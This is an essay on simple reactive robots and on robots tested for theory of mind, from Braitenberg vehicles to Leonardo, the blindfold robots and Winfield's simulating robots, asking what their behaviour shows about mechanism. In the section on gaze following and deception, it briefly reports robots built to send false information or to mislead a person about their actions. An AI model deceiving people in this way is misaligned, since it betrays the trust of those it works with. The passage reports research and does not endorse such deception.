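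Whether the vehicle turns towards the lamp or away from it depends on where its sensors point as well as on its wiring. In the derivation, we assumed that the left sensor reads higher when the lamp is on the left. If we angle the sensors across the vehicle's nose, so that each one looks towards the opposite side, the difference in readings changes sign and the uncrossed vehicle steers towards the lamp. An observer who saw only the path could not tell whether the builder had crossed the wires or turned the sensors. Smart points out more generally that much of the complexity of these vehicles' behaviour comes from how the controller interacts with the sensors' placement and direction, and with the surroundings.

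The sign of *k* matters too. In the vehicles Braitenberg describes in his chapter "Love", light slows the motors. The uncrossed version turns towards the lamp, slows as it approaches and, with the right settings, stops in front of it.

### Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built real machines of this sort in the 1940s. Chen, Hwu and colleagues (2020), in *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*, describe how his "tortoises" worked. A light sensor controlled the steering so that a tortoise headed for a light source. When its shell hit something, a switch closed, and the tortoise backed up and turned away. When its batteries ran low, it went to a charging hutch that Walter had marked with a light.

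A tortoise is close to a reflex robot, but its battery charge varies with how long it has been running, so its state depends partly on its past. It fits the definition only if we count the charge as one more sensor reading.

Walter readily described the tortoises in psychological terms. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Michael Dawson, quotes a long list of abilities that Walter hoped to simulate, including curiosity, foresight and "the elements of social accommodation".

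The most famous episode involved a mirror. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that went out when its light sensor picked up enough light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection could reach the sensor and switch the lamp off, which removed the reflection and let the lamp come on again. Walter described the tortoise flickering and jigging at the glass, and suggested that in an animal this might count as evidence of some self-awareness. But a lamp and a sensor that affect each other through the mirror are enough to produce the loop, without any representation of a self. Even real self-recognition would not amount to passing a theory-of-mind test, because the mirror setup involves no second agent with a view of its own.

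The tortoise's own lamp may not have caused the episode, because a mirror is also an obstacle. A tortoise that kept bumping into it would back up, turn and return to the light whether or not its lamp was working. Walter's description does not separate the two causes, but disconnecting the lamp or covering the mirror with clear matt plastic could. The claim was also hard to check on the original machines, because most of them disappeared after a motorcycle accident ended Walter's career in 1970. Owen Holland searched for them and located one in 1995. In *From Bricks to Brains*, Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010) give instructions for building a LEGO tortoise with its own lamps and revisit what they call the mirror dance. A copy can show that a mechanism is sufficient for such a dance, but not that it caused the one Walter saw.

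### Robots that tidy up by accident

The Didabots are a clearer case, because we can trace every step from the rule to the result. Maris and te Boekhorst reported on these small robots in 1996, and *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (Wilson and Golonka, 2013) explains the experiment. Each robot had infrared detectors around its body and one rule, to turn away from any obstacle it detected. The experimenters switched off the front detector, so each robot could sense obstacles beside and behind it but not straight ahead. They then released several robots among scattered white blocks.

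A robot that met a block head-on did not detect it and kept driving, pushing the block along. Eventually another block or a wall came within range of a side detector. The robot turned away from this new obstacle and left the first block behind, often next to the second. After a while the blocks stood in heaps, and the floor looked as if someone had tidied it.

The result depends on the fit between the block and the body. The working detectors on either side of the front must be far enough apart for a block to fit between them. If they are too close together, they detect the block and the robot, following the same rule as before, turns away, so no heaps form. By the same reasoning, using larger blocks or switching the front detector back on should also end the tidying. The geometry probably helps to preserve the heaps as well, since two blocks side by side may be too wide to fit between the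 detectors.

Wilson and Golonka conclude that the robots are "only trying to avoid obstacles", not tidying. Even the word "trying" implies an aim, which shows how hard it is to describe such a machine without crediting it with one. A plainer description is that a detector's signal changes the wheel speeds. How tidy the outcome looks also depends on the scoring. Maris and te Boekhorst counted blocks that ended up against a wall as lost, but a casual visitor might have thought they were neatly put away.

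Later robots gathered objects with even less sensing and computation. In *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute*, each robot could detect only whether something was in its direct line of sight, not how far away it was. It could not store earlier readings or do arithmetic. The researchers found the controllers by simulated evolution, a search that scores many candidate controllers, keeps the best, varies them at random and repeats. The robots could gather objects even when they could not distinguish objects from other robots, but they did significantly better when they could tell them apart.

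The Didabots' single rule concerns only obstacles. In the second study, however, the researchers were looking for controllers that cluster objects, so clustering was their goal, even if no robot represented it. An observer who inferred a purpose from the heaps these later robots made would be right about the designers but not the robots.

### A cricket that seems to choose

Female crickets prefer the males with the loudest songs. Wilson and Golonka describe how a female can find such a male without comparing several and picking one. She has an eardrum on each front leg, and a tube connects the two. Sound from one side reaches the nearer eardrum directly and also through the tube from the other eardrum. The two signals are out of step, which strengthens the response on the side the sound comes from. Nerve cells connected to the eardrums make her turn towards the side where they are more active.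 These cells respond most strongly to the sound pattern of her own species, so other songs have less effect.

Barbara Webb built robots with these basic capacities and no stored information about songs, and they reproduced the form of the female's search. The comparison between males happens in the robot's ears and in its turning, so it ends up at the loudest one without any part that ranks them.

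The robots also led to the prediction that real female crickets respond to the start of a chirp rather than judging a whole song. Observations supported this, since females begin to move before they could have processed an entire song. This makes the cricket case stronger than the Didabot case, because a robot that reproduces an animal's behaviour shows only one possible way to produce it, and here there is some evidence that the animal uses the same way.

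### Finding a corner without a map

Dawson's chapter discusses the reorientation task, which researchers long explained with internal maps. An animal has to find a target corner again in an arena, usually a rectangular one. Without landmarks, the diagonally opposite corner fits equally well, because both corners have, for example, a long wall on the right and a short wall on the left. Rats go to the two corners about equally often, and researchers call choosing the opposite corner a rotational error. One influential explanation is that the animal has a mental module that encodes the shape of the space.

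Lund and Miglino (1998) tested whether a robot could make the same error without encoding any shape. They used a Khepera, a puck-shaped robot with two wheels and eight proximity sensors. Its controller was a set of weights connecting the sensors to the motors. They found the weights by simulated evolution, scoring each controller only on how close it brought the robot to the target. After 30 generations, the robot reached the target from eight starting positions in 41% of trials and the opposite corner in another 41%. Together these make up 82% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the robot picked corners at random.

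LibreTexts explains how the robot did this. When no wall was in range, the weights made it drive in a gentle curve to the left. From all eight starting positions, this curve took it to a long wall. It then turned left and followed the wall until it stopped in a corner. Since a rectangle looks the same after half a turn, following one long wall leads to the target and following the other leads to the opposite corner. The robot never measured a wall, and it reached a long one rather than a short one because of the curve, the starting positions and the size of the arena.

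The robot did worse in an arena of even slightly different size, as one would expect if its success depended on a curve that fitted one particular rectangle. But a change of size does not always reveal that a robot lacks a map. Stefano Nolfi (2002) ran the evolution for 500 generations in arenas of several sizes and got robots that coped with all of them, still without representing the arena's shape. His robots drove into a corner, turned to about 45 degrees from one of its walls, and then turned left or right depending on which side that wall was on. This last turn sent them along a long wall.

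According to Nolfi, the robot measures the walls by moving. Just after it leaves a corner, a wall it finds at about 45 degrees on its left is a long one, and a wall at the same angle on its right is a short one. The robot's position and heading carry the information that it has left a corner, which the controller does not record.

Hundreds of rounds of selection shaped the weights to fit the arena, so a defender of maps could object that the weights contain knowledge of it in another form. The objection has some merit, because the information about rectangles came from that selection. But Lund and Miglino claimed only that the robot has no explicit representation of the arena's shape, and the objection doesn't contradict that. It also doesn't undermine the main result, that rotational errors are weak evidence for a mental module that encodes geometry.

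Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson built a LEGO robot called antiSLAM. They chose the name to mock SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), a family of methods by which a robot builds a map and finds its position on it. AntiSLAM has two sonar sensors, two light sensors and two sensors that detect whether its wheels are turning. It also has four layers of control. The first slows a motor when an obstacle is near, the second turns the robot when it is stuck, the third keeps it closer to walls on its right than to walls on its left, and the fourth draws it towards bright light.

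antiSLAM reliably found the target corner when it was lit, but made rotational errors without the light. When the experimenters lit a wrong corner instead, its choices resembled those of animals that have to weigh a landmark against the shape of the room. In antiSLAM, the light sensors and the sonar both affect the speeds of the same two motors, and no part of the robot represents even the goal. A psychologist might explain similar choices in an animal by saying that it combines two kinds of knowledge.

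Dawson adds that the path an agent takes is a crucial measure that studies of reorientation rarely report. This seems right, because antiSLAM looks like an animal consulting a map if we record only the corners where it ends up, but its path shows it hugging walls and getting stuck.

### Robots shaped like rat pups

The robots described so far reproduced behaviour that people had already seen, but robots built at the University of California, Davis, to study very young rats did something that the group had not noticed in the animals. The university news article *Robots That Act Like Rats* describes the project, led by engineer Sanjay Joshi and psychologist Jeffrey Schank. Rat pups of seven to ten days can neither see nor hear. In a rectangular arena, they move until they hit a wall, feel their way along it until their nose is in a corner, and then mostly stay there. An observer could easily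 say that a pup is looking for shelter.

The robots were about a foot long, with a tapered snout like a pup's and touch sensors all the way round. Joshi's laboratory programmed them to stay in contact with whatever they touched. In a similar arena they followed the walls and bumped repeatedly into corners, although the program contained no instructions about walls or corners. They kept going around the arena instead of settling in a corner as the pups did, and they favoured one wall. When the researchers went back to their recordings of the pups, they found that the pups favoured one wall too.

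The robots matched the pups in some respects and clearly differed in another. They also surprised the people who had written every rule, since even someone who knows a controller completely may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular body and arena.

In 2006, the group reported comparing pups with robots of this kind that moved at random. A random controller is even simpler than a reflex because it chooses movements without using the sensors. To the extent that such a robot behaves like a pup, the likeness must come from the shape of its body and the walls around it. *Modeling the influence of morphology on the movement ecology of groups of infant rats* (May, Schank and Joshi, 2011) cites this work for the claim that body shape appears to strongly determine what infant rats do in an arena.

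Their own study used simulated rats rather than physical robots. They gave the simulated rats bodies of one, two or three segments, to vary how flexible they were, and compared groups of them with groups of real pups:

| Simulated body | Share of measures similar to 7-day-old pups | Share of measures similar to 10-day-old pups |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | 66% | 0% |
| Two segments | 33% | 0% |
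| Three segments | 83% | 0% |

The three-segment body matched the younger pups best, but the two-segment body did no better than the one-segment body. It should have done better if flexibility simply made the model more realistic. May and colleagues say it is too early to decide which model fits best.

The ten-day-old pups are more informative, because after three more days of growth no model could reproduce the real animals' behaviour. May and colleagues suggest that older pups control the segments of their bodies more actively, or that the brain has more influence over their movements. The body therefore explains much less of the behaviour at ten days than at seven, even though someone watching the two groups might describe both as huddling or exploring. Comparisons like this one are a first step towards controls that measure how much the body contributes to behaviour in a test.

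Sullivan, Loughlin and colleagues (2015) later reported using simulated evolution to match the behaviour of individual pups, in *Genetic algorithms produce individual robotic rat pup behaviors…*. As with the simulated food-hiding birds, the match does not show how the real animals produce the behaviour.

### Do observers overestimate what they watch?

Braitenberg used his vehicles to argue that nobody can determine a hidden mechanism exactly from behaviour alone, because many different mechanisms behave identically. He added that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity". Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student assignment, quotes the passage.

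The first claim is a matter of logic, and it is also why an experimenter who records only cues and choices cannot tell a behaviour rule from mind-reading. The second claim is about people and does not follow from the first. If many mechanisms fit the behaviour, some are simpler than the true one, and an observer could just as well choose one that is too simple.

Braitenberg expected observers to overestimate a mechanism's complexity because analysis is harder than invention. It is easy to put together two sensors and two motors and see what they do, but someone who starts from the behaviour has to search for a mechanism. An observer of the Didabots might divide their tidying into finding a block, carrying it, finding a heap and putting the block down, and then suppose that the robot has a part for each step. The robot has only one rule, and the rest of the behaviour comes from the gap between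 its detectors. The observer counts too many parts because he looks for all of them inside the controller.

Simple rules can also make a group look as if it has a leader and a plan. Wilson and Golonka report that two rules account for the way a wolf pack surrounds its prey. Each wolf moves towards the prey until it reaches a minimum safe distance, and then moves away from any other wolves that are also close to the prey. These rules use only the animals' positions. Real wolves may still have a plan, but an observer cannot infer one from the circle alone.

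Braitenberg said that we tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it from the outside, but we sometimes underestimate it. Anyone who concluded from the seven-day-old pups that a simple simulated body was enough would have underestimated the ten-day-olds. A complicated robot that sits still will also look simpler than it is.

The Swarthmore assignment asked students to test the claim. They ran a simulation of three robots with the same controller, which made each robot turn towards light and back away when it got stuck. Two robots carried a light on their backs, which attracted the others. Each student showed the simulation to three people for at least five minutes and asked what the robots were doing. The student then noted whether the viewers used words such as "likes" or "wants", and whether they thought the robots' controls were more elaborate than they were.

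Asking these two questions separately was sensible, because people often use psychological words for things they don't believe have minds. Only the second question addresses complexity. Even so, three observers per student are too few to establish a tendency, and all the robots were simple, so almost any wrong guess would have been too high. A fairer test would mix simple and complicated controllers that produce similar movements, and ask observers to judge how much each robot stores and computes. If Braitenberg is right, observers should overestimate the simple controllers by more than they underestimate the complicated ones.

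## Which robots have passed tests of understanding others, and by what mechanism?

At least two physical robots have passed versions of the false-belief task. According to their builders, each robot kept one record of where an object was and another of where someone else had last seen it. The engineers designed the robots to keep separate records, so the robots did not have to discover how to do this.

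Neither of these robots was a reflex robot, and a limited search found no experiment in which a physical reflex robot took a standard theory-of-mind test, although one may exist. A robot's pass means more if we know its reflex baseline, the score that a reflex robot gets on the same test in the same body and layout. Without that score, we have to work out from each robot's program and test procedure how much of its success depended on keeping track of other minds.

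Some studies use setups that resemble theory-of-mind tests for another purpose. *A correlational analysis of multiagent sensorimotor interactions* (2017) introduces the Sally-Anne task, then describes two robot arms facing each other and an object that slides between them and, much like Sally's marble, disappears from view under boxes. But its correlational analysis is about sorting entities into autonomous and controllable ones, which does not require working out what anyone believes.

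### Gaze following and deception

Roboticists often begin with skills that children develop before they understand false beliefs. In 2002 Brian Scassellati described a theory of mind for Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cog could find faces, track eyes and distinguish animate from inanimate things, according to *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018). Other groups worked on shared attention, or looking at the same thing as someone else. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) lists robot models of it by Nagai and colleagues and by Fasel, Triesch and colleagues.

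A robot could learn to follow gaze without representing that anyone sees anything. Suppose it gets a reward whenever its camera lands on something colourful, and people tend to look at colourful things. Turning the camera the way a face is pointing will then bring a reward more often than turning it at random, so a learning program will learn to link the angle of a face with a camera movement. After learning, even a reflex robot could apply this link, because the face is in view when it has to act. The robot might also follow the "gaze" of someone in an opaque blindfold, if it could still detect which way the head was pointing.

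Some researchers treat deception as a sign of theory of mind, but a robot can deceive without estimating what anyone will think. Winfield mentions a game of hide and seek by Wagner and Arkin in which the hiding robot sends the seeker false information. A robot could do this by following an instruction to report the wrong place. Winfield also describes a robot by Gray and Breazeal that does need to estimate what the other party will think. It simulates how a person would perceive its possible actions, then picks actions that will mislead the person about what it is doing.

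### A network that learned competitive feeding

*Standoff*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, simulates the competitive feeding test without a physical robot. The subject and an opponent face each other across five boxes on a small grid. A large treat and a small treat go into the boxes one at a time, each visible for a moment, and may then change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then heads for the best treat it has seen. It is closer to the boxes than the subject is, so it wins if both choose the same one. The subject should therefore take the large treat unless the opponent is going to that box.

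Michelson and colleagues trained a convolutional LSTM, a neural network that processes a series of images and carries information from one to the next. It had no part designed to represent beliefs. Every training example came with the correct choice of box. The researchers varied the order and timing of events and the positions of the treats, which gave 47,040 different trials. Networks trained on the full range of situations chose the correct box at least 97% of the time.

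The networks did much worse when training left some situations out. One group trained on every kind of trial without an opponent, plus trials in which the opponent knew where both treats were, much as an experimenter might prepare an animal for the test. These networks did poorly with opponents who had missed an event or had a false belief. In general, the networks were nearly perfect in new situations where the correct choice was the same size of treat as in training, and poor in others. Michelson and colleagues conclude that they tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

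The training examples make such a pattern easy to learn. An opponent who knows the location of both treats always takes the large one, so the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent" gives a perfect score. The examples fit equally well with the idea that opponents go to the best treat they have seen, but the networks' later errors suggest that they learned something closer to the simpler rule.

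The failures are a little less damaging than they look, because a subject could not have worked out every answer in advance. For example, the designers chose to make an opponent that had seen neither treat go to the nearest box. Even a person who understood false beliefs perfectly would have had to guess this.

The network carries information forward from earlier images, so it is not a reflex controller. But it shows that a system with no purpose-built theory of mind can score almost perfectly on a varied test if it has trained on the same kinds of trial. A high score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the system trained on.

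### Leonardo's record of what people have seen

Breazeal and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a record of other people's beliefs into their robot from the start. Leonardo is a physical humanoid that can move in 65 independent ways. At each moment its sensors produce a set of observations *O*, which update its record of the world. To update its record of what a person believes, the program first removes everything that the person cannot see:

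*O*′ = { *P*(*o*) : *o* ∈ *O* and *V*(*o*) = 1 }

Here *V*(*o*) is 1 if the observed thing lies within a cone in front of the person and no known obstacle blocks the view, and *P* converts its position to the person's point of view. The robot then processes *O*′ with the same program it uses for its own observations. If someone swaps the contents of two boxes while the person is out of the room, the robot's own record changes but its record for that person does not.

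Leonardo uses its record of the person's beliefs to work out what the person wants. It matches the person's movements to actions it can perform itself, then looks for the goal the action would serve if those beliefs were true. When someone struggles with the lock on a box where she last saw cookies, Leonardo infers that she wants cookies, even if the box now contains chips.

The researchers tested this on live variants of the Sally-Anne task. Someone hid cookies in box A and chips in box B. A person working with the researchers later tried to open a box, and the subject could help by providing the right food from a separate supply. Twenty human volunteers did the same tasks. The table gives the volunteers' procedure, and its last column shows how a simple fixed rule would do. The rule is to provide cookies when someone tries to open A and chips when someone tries to open B or C.

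| Situation | Correct food | Volunteers who gave it (of 20) | Would the fixed rule succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person saw the food hidden and tries box B | Chips | 16 | Yes |
| The person missed a swap and tries box A | Cookies | 14 | Yes |
| The person missed a swap and tries box C, which holds the key to B | Chips | 13 | Yes |
| One of two people missed a swap and tries box A | Cookies | 14 | Yes |
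| The other saw the swap and also tries box A | Chips | 13 | No |

Leonardo provided the correct food in all five situations. It was not dexterous enough to hand anything over, so it used a control panel to open one of two small boxes next to the person. When the researchers took the panel away, Leonardo pointed to where the person should look, or did nothing if the person was already at the right box.

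The robot had some advantages over the volunteers. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on people and objects to within a millimetre, and the program kept everything it recorded. Several volunteers found it hard to remember where the food was and who knew about it. Some helped by pointing instead of giving food, but the table does not count pointing. Breazeal and colleagues list a single outcome for each of the robot's tasks, so we don't know how often it would have failed over many runs.

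A reflex robot could follow the fixed rule, because it would only need to sense which box the person was trying to open. The rule succeeds in four of the five situations because the cookies always start in A, and someone who missed the swap still goes to A for cookies. It fails only for the person who saw the swap. A slightly longer rule could cover that case too by using the headbands, which carried a different pattern of markers for each person. The pattern doesn't encode what its wearer knows, but on a single run it would be enough to tell the informed person from the uninformed one.

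Leonardo's score alone could not have ruled out such a rule, but its builders' description of its program does. The fixed rule would have failed in the robot's version of the task with two people, where the cookies and chips started in each other's places. The score would have been much better evidence if the starting places and the roles of the two people had been varied in every task.

Breazeal and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by switching perspective taking off. They used a simulated Leonardo because the physical robot could not handle the blocks. A teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks but left a blue block empty, because a barrier hid it from her but not from the robot. The program learned to fill all the holes when perspective taking was on, and all except the blue block's when it was off. The blocks and the demonstration were the same, so the difference must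 come from the part of the program that estimates what the teacher can see.

The researchers compared these results with those of 41 human learners, some of whom had a teacher present while others saw only pictures. In every task and condition, the robot learned the rule that was most popular among the people. But with a teacher present, only 6 of 20 people learned the most popular rule, which was to fill all the holes, and 13 came up with rules that fitted neither of the researchers' two categories. The simulated robot therefore reproduced the effect of taking the teacher's perspective better than the range of human answers.

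### The robot blindfold test

Leonardo's builders told it when a person could see something. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, had their robots learn part of this from experience. They adapted the blindfold test that Senju and colleagues had used with infants, and ran it on physical humanoid robots.

One group of robots trained with an opaque blindfold and the other with a transparent one that looked the same to them. An experimenter held the blindfold between the robot's camera and an object and asked where the object was. The robot learned to give the location if it could still see the object, and otherwise to report that it could not. It never saw another robot wearing the blindfold during this stage. The 160 training trials also covered what happens when the robot turns away and when an object moves. In another 50 trials, the robot learned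 that an object stays in place when a box hides it.

In the test, each robot watched a blue robot while an experimenter hid a toy ladybird in a yellow box on the left. The experimenter put the blindfold in front of the blue robot, moved the ladybird to a green box on the right and removed the blindfold. The experimenter first asked where the ladybird was "according to the blue robot". Robots that knew the blindfold as opaque pointed to the yellow box, and those that knew it as transparent pointed to the green one. When asked where they themselves thought it was, both groups pointed to the green box. The robots passed all 20 runs of this test and all 20 runs of a version in which the blue robot either turned away or kept watching.

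As with the infants and apes, the events that the robots watched cannot explain the difference between the groups. Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of a blindfold could explain it. When they put the blindfold on the desk, or somewhere else where it did not block the blue robot's view, both groups correctly answered that the blue robot had seen the ladybird move. For this control, however, the researchers had added training in which the blindfold was present but did not block the robot's own view.

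The robots learned less than the result might suggest. Before any learning, image-recognition software reduced each scene to a short list, which included whose view it was, where the object was and whether that robot was wearing a blindfold. The software counted the robot itself as blindfolded if cloth covered most of its camera image, and another robot as blindfolded if cloth covered that robot's face. These two situations look very different, but the program gave them the same code and passed both through the same trained network. Once a robot had learned that this code meant it could see nothing, the program could apply this to the blue robot without further learning.

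For an infant, the hardest part may be connecting darkness in front of her own eyes with a cloth over someone else's face. The designers built this connection into the robots, along with separate stores for the robot's own belief and the other robot's belief. The wording of the question determined which store the program used. The pass shows that a robot can combine its own experience with this built-in framework to predict what another robot believes, but not that it could have worked out for itself that others see as it does.

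Zeng and colleagues weakened parts of the program to find out which ones mattered. When they reduced the hidden layer of one network from three units to two or fewer, a robot could still learn what the blindfold did to its own view, but it could not apply this to the other robot. It also failed when they cut the connections that suppress its own view of the scene or its own belief about the ladybird. We learn more about the mechanism from these experiments than from the 20 successful runs, which mainly show that the program and cameras worked reliably in one layout. The experiments do not show that human brains work the same way, although the researchers named parts of the program after brain areas.

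Other programs have passed Sally-Anne tests in other ways. Zeng and colleagues mention a robot by Milliez and colleagues that reasoned explicitly about where objects could be and generated beliefs from this. They also describe a model by Berthiaume and colleagues whose input included whether the agent had seen the object move, so the model did not have to work out what the agent could see. ToMnet, a simulated observer by Rabinowitz and colleagues, learned to predict other agents from their past behaviour and also passed. But Michelson and colleagues say that it works only in situations similar to those in its training, a weakness they also found in their own network.

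### Winfield's robots that simulate others

Each of Winfield's robots predicts what others will do by running an onboard simulator of itself and its surroundings. Its builders programmed both the simulator and the procedure for using it. Before the robot acts, it tries out its possible next actions in the simulator, estimates the consequences for itself and others, and avoids actions that would lead to harm.

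In one experiment, a small wheeled robot called an e-puck had to reach the end of a corridor while five others moved around in it, only avoiding obstacles. The first robot used a simulation to predict where the others would go, and updated its predictions every half second. It assumed that each would continue in a straight line at the same speed unless something was in its way. Compared with a purely reactive approach, the robot travelled slightly farther, but the chance that another robot would come too close fell to zero.

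This comparison resembles a reflex baseline because it measures what prediction adds to reactive control on the same task. But the task was to avoid collisions, which did not require working out what another robot knew or believed. The robot predicted the others' movements much as it might predict a rolling ball's. Winfield can call this artificial theory of mind because his definition requires only explaining and predicting the actions of oneself and other intelligent agents, not attributing mental states.

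In another experiment, two simulating robots approached each other head-on. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other, both turned into each other's path and did a short "dance" before getting past, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Winfield suggests that this arguably demonstrates false beliefs, because each robot wrongly predicted that the other would keep going straight. But even if the robots had false beliefs, they did not attribute false beliefs to each other.

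Winfield and his colleagues also built what they call an ethical robot. In a version with humanoid NAO robots, one robot played a human heading for danger, and the ethical robot left its own route to block it. In some experiments, the ethical robot could first call out "danger!" If the other robot replied that it had understood, the ethical robot changed its label for that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene. The label works as a simple record of whether the other robot is aware of the danger, but a rule to leave a robot alone once it gives the right reply would lead to the same behaviour.

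When two robots headed for danger at once, the ethical robot switched from one to the other partway through three of five trials. It switched because its program re-evaluated the situation about once a second and sometimes got a different result, though an onlooker could easily think it was agonising over whom to save.

The robot in the imitation experiment comes closest to attributing something to another agent. It watched another robot travel to a place and then had to copy what that robot was trying to do. The observer copied a detour if the direct path had been open, but went straight to the destination if an obstacle had forced the detour. It did this by simulating different ways to reach each possible goal and comparing them with what it had seen. Chimpanzees made a similar distinction in the experiment with the foot and the light.

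The observer therefore used a model of the demonstrator's options to infer a goal, which goes beyond copying a path. This was easier because both robots were of the same kind, so the observer could use its model of itself as a model of the other. Inferring the goal was also less demanding than inferring a false belief, because the observer could see all the relevant obstacles.

Winfield says he realised only afterwards that the experiments were work on theory of mind, and that the robots fall far short of full theory of mind. He is "quite sure" that none of them would pass Premack and Woodruff's tests.

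### The 2015 "self-awareness" demonstration

A better-known demonstration used three NAO robots at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2015. According to Popular Science's *Self-Aware Robot Shows Progress of AI*, the researchers programmed the robots to treat two of them as having taken a "dumbing pill". The pill was a button that silenced two robots, and none of the three knew which two. An experimenter asked which pill they had received. The robot that could still speak stood up and said it did not know. It then recognised its own voice and corrected itself, because a silenced robot could not have spoken.

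The researchers adapted the task from the king's wise men puzzle, in which each man has to work out the colour of his own hat. In the usual version, a wise man gets the answer by considering what the others can see and why they have not spoken up. The robots' version does not require this reasoning. The speaking robot only has to connect a sound with its own attempt to speak, and it would reach the same conclusion if the other two robots were not there, so the demonstration is not a theory-of-mind test.

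The result is also weak evidence of self-awareness. A loudspeaker with a microphone could make the same inference if it checked for a sound whenever it tried to play one. The robot also has a program that uses this information to deduce which pill it took, which is a real achievement in automated reasoning but doesn't show whether the robot has experiences. Gizmodo's *This Robot Just Passed a Rudimentary Self-awareness Test* cautiously called the result "simulation rather than emulation". Popular Science was more generous and described "a glimmer of self-consciousness". The two differ in how they describe the result, but neither disputes what the robot did.

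### Do social robots need a theory of mind?

Most of this work assumes that a robot will get along better with people if it can infer their mental states. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that researchers rely too heavily on this assumption. He thinks they treat behaviour as the product of hidden mental states, equate understanding with inferring those states, and assume that an onlooker can work out what an action means without taking part. The false-belief task fits this description well, because the child watches a story that she cannot influence.

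Jung draws on research into how people make sense of each other when they interact. He argues that a raised hand has no fixed meaning and becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. A robot should therefore treat its actions partly as ways of finding out what is going on, and adjust if people do not respond as expected. He cites work by Sadigh and colleagues on self-driving cars that take account of how their movements affect other drivers, but admits that such systems have so far handled only specific tasks, such as changing lanes.

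If Jung is right that robots can coordinate with people without inferring their mental states, smooth coordination is poor evidence that a robot has a theory of mind.

A record of what people believe can still help a robot. When the person struggled with the lock on a box that no longer contained the cookies, a robot that responded only to her actions might have helped her open it and discovered the mistake when she saw the chips. Leonardo could help sooner because it had kept track of what she had missed. Jung accepts that theory of mind is useful in some situations, but objects to making it the foundation for all social behaviour in robots. He supports this with an argument rather than an experiment, so his prediction that the current approach will plateau remains untested.

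In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) argue that researchers who study interaction between humans and robots treat theory of mind as an established fact, although many scholars have found serious problems with the concept. One criticism is that it is neuronormative, meaning that it takes one kind of human mind as the standard. A test that measures how closely a robot's answers match a typical person's therefore does not show that different answers reflect a lack of understanding.

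*Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* describes the main psychological theories of the human mind as too high-level and too human-centred to apply directly to robots. Leonardo and the blindfold robots show that engineers can still use such theories as inspiration, but they must decide in advance what counts as seeing, which objects matter and how a robot's view corresponds to someone else's.

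The systems differ mainly in how much of this their designers supplied:

| System | Physical or simulated | Programmed | Learned | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff network | Simulated | The grid, the opponent's behaviour and the correct answers for training | Which box to choose | High scores are possible without a purpose-built theory of mind, but they transfer poorly |
| Leonardo, helping tasks | Physical | What people can see, separate belief records and possible goals | How human movements map onto its body | A built-in record of beliefs can guide useful help |
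| Leonardo, block tasks | Simulated | Perspective taking and the learning method | Which blocks to fill or mark | Estimating the teacher's view changes what the robot learns |
| Blindfold robots | Physical | The match between self and other, and separate belief stores | What the blindfold does to their own view, and that hidden objects stay put | Own experience can support a false-belief answer within a built-in framework |
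| Winfield's corridor robot | Physical and simulated | The simulator and the assumption of straight-line movement | Nothing | Predicting movement improves safety, with no beliefs attributed |
| Winfield's imitating robot | Robot experiment | The simulator and the method for comparing possible goals | The demonstrator's goal on each run | A robot can infer a goal by considering another robot's options |
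| NAO "self-awareness" robot | Physical | The rules of the puzzle and the logical reasoning | Nothing reported | A robot can draw a conclusion about itself from hearing its own voice |

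## How could a reflex robot pass a test of what a rival can see?

A reflex robot could pass the competitive feeding test, in which the subject should choose the food its rival cannot see, if the screen that hides the food also shades one of the robot's sensors. The example below uses geometry, not experimental data, to work out the reflex baseline for one imaginary arena and how much that baseline changes when a sensor or a screen moves by a few centimetres.

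### The arena and the scoring

All distances are in centimetres. The robot starts at (0, 0) and faces a rival at (0, 200), with *x* increasing to the robot's right. One piece of food lies at (−50, 100) and the other at (50, 100). A thin opaque screen stands just beyond the right-hand piece, at *y* = 110, and runs from *x* = 5 to *x* = 70. The rival's line of sight to that piece crosses the screen at *x* = 45, so the rival cannot see it, but it can see the left-hand piece. Nothing stands between the robot and either piece, so a subject that worked out what the rival could see would go right.

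The rival has a small lamp next to its eyes, and the lamp shines equally in all directions. Robot builders have used lamps as opponents before. In *Go Big or Go Home*, Sanoubari (2026) simulated two-wheeled robots that turned away from a lamp representing a predator, and noted that people might interpret this as fear. When a robot received a signal from another robot, it turned towards the lamp instead, and people might think it knew that help was nearby.

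The experimenter scores the robot's direction before the rival moves. If the robot has turned right before it reaches *y* = 40, it passes. If it hasn't turned by then, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which piece counts as its choice, so a robot that always drives straight passes half the time.

This resembles one of the measures in the original chimpanzee study. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) reports that the original experimenters agreed after each trial which way the subordinate had been heading about halfway to the food. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli preferred to record the first piece an animal reached for or touched, because their own chimpanzees often walked right over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door.

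They also found that counting the food each animal ends up with can mislead. In their version of the test, subordinates got more hidden food than visible food but showed no preference for the hidden piece in their first reaches. The rival usually took the visible piece, leaving only the hidden one. The example therefore uses a measure taken before the rival moves.

### A robot with wide-set sensors

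The robot has two wheels, 20 cm apart, and a light sensor on each side, level with the axle. Its wires are uncrossed, as in Braitenberg's "coward", so each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. A wheel runs at 10 cm per second when its sensor is in shade and 14 when the lamp lights that sensor. The robot cannot detect food.

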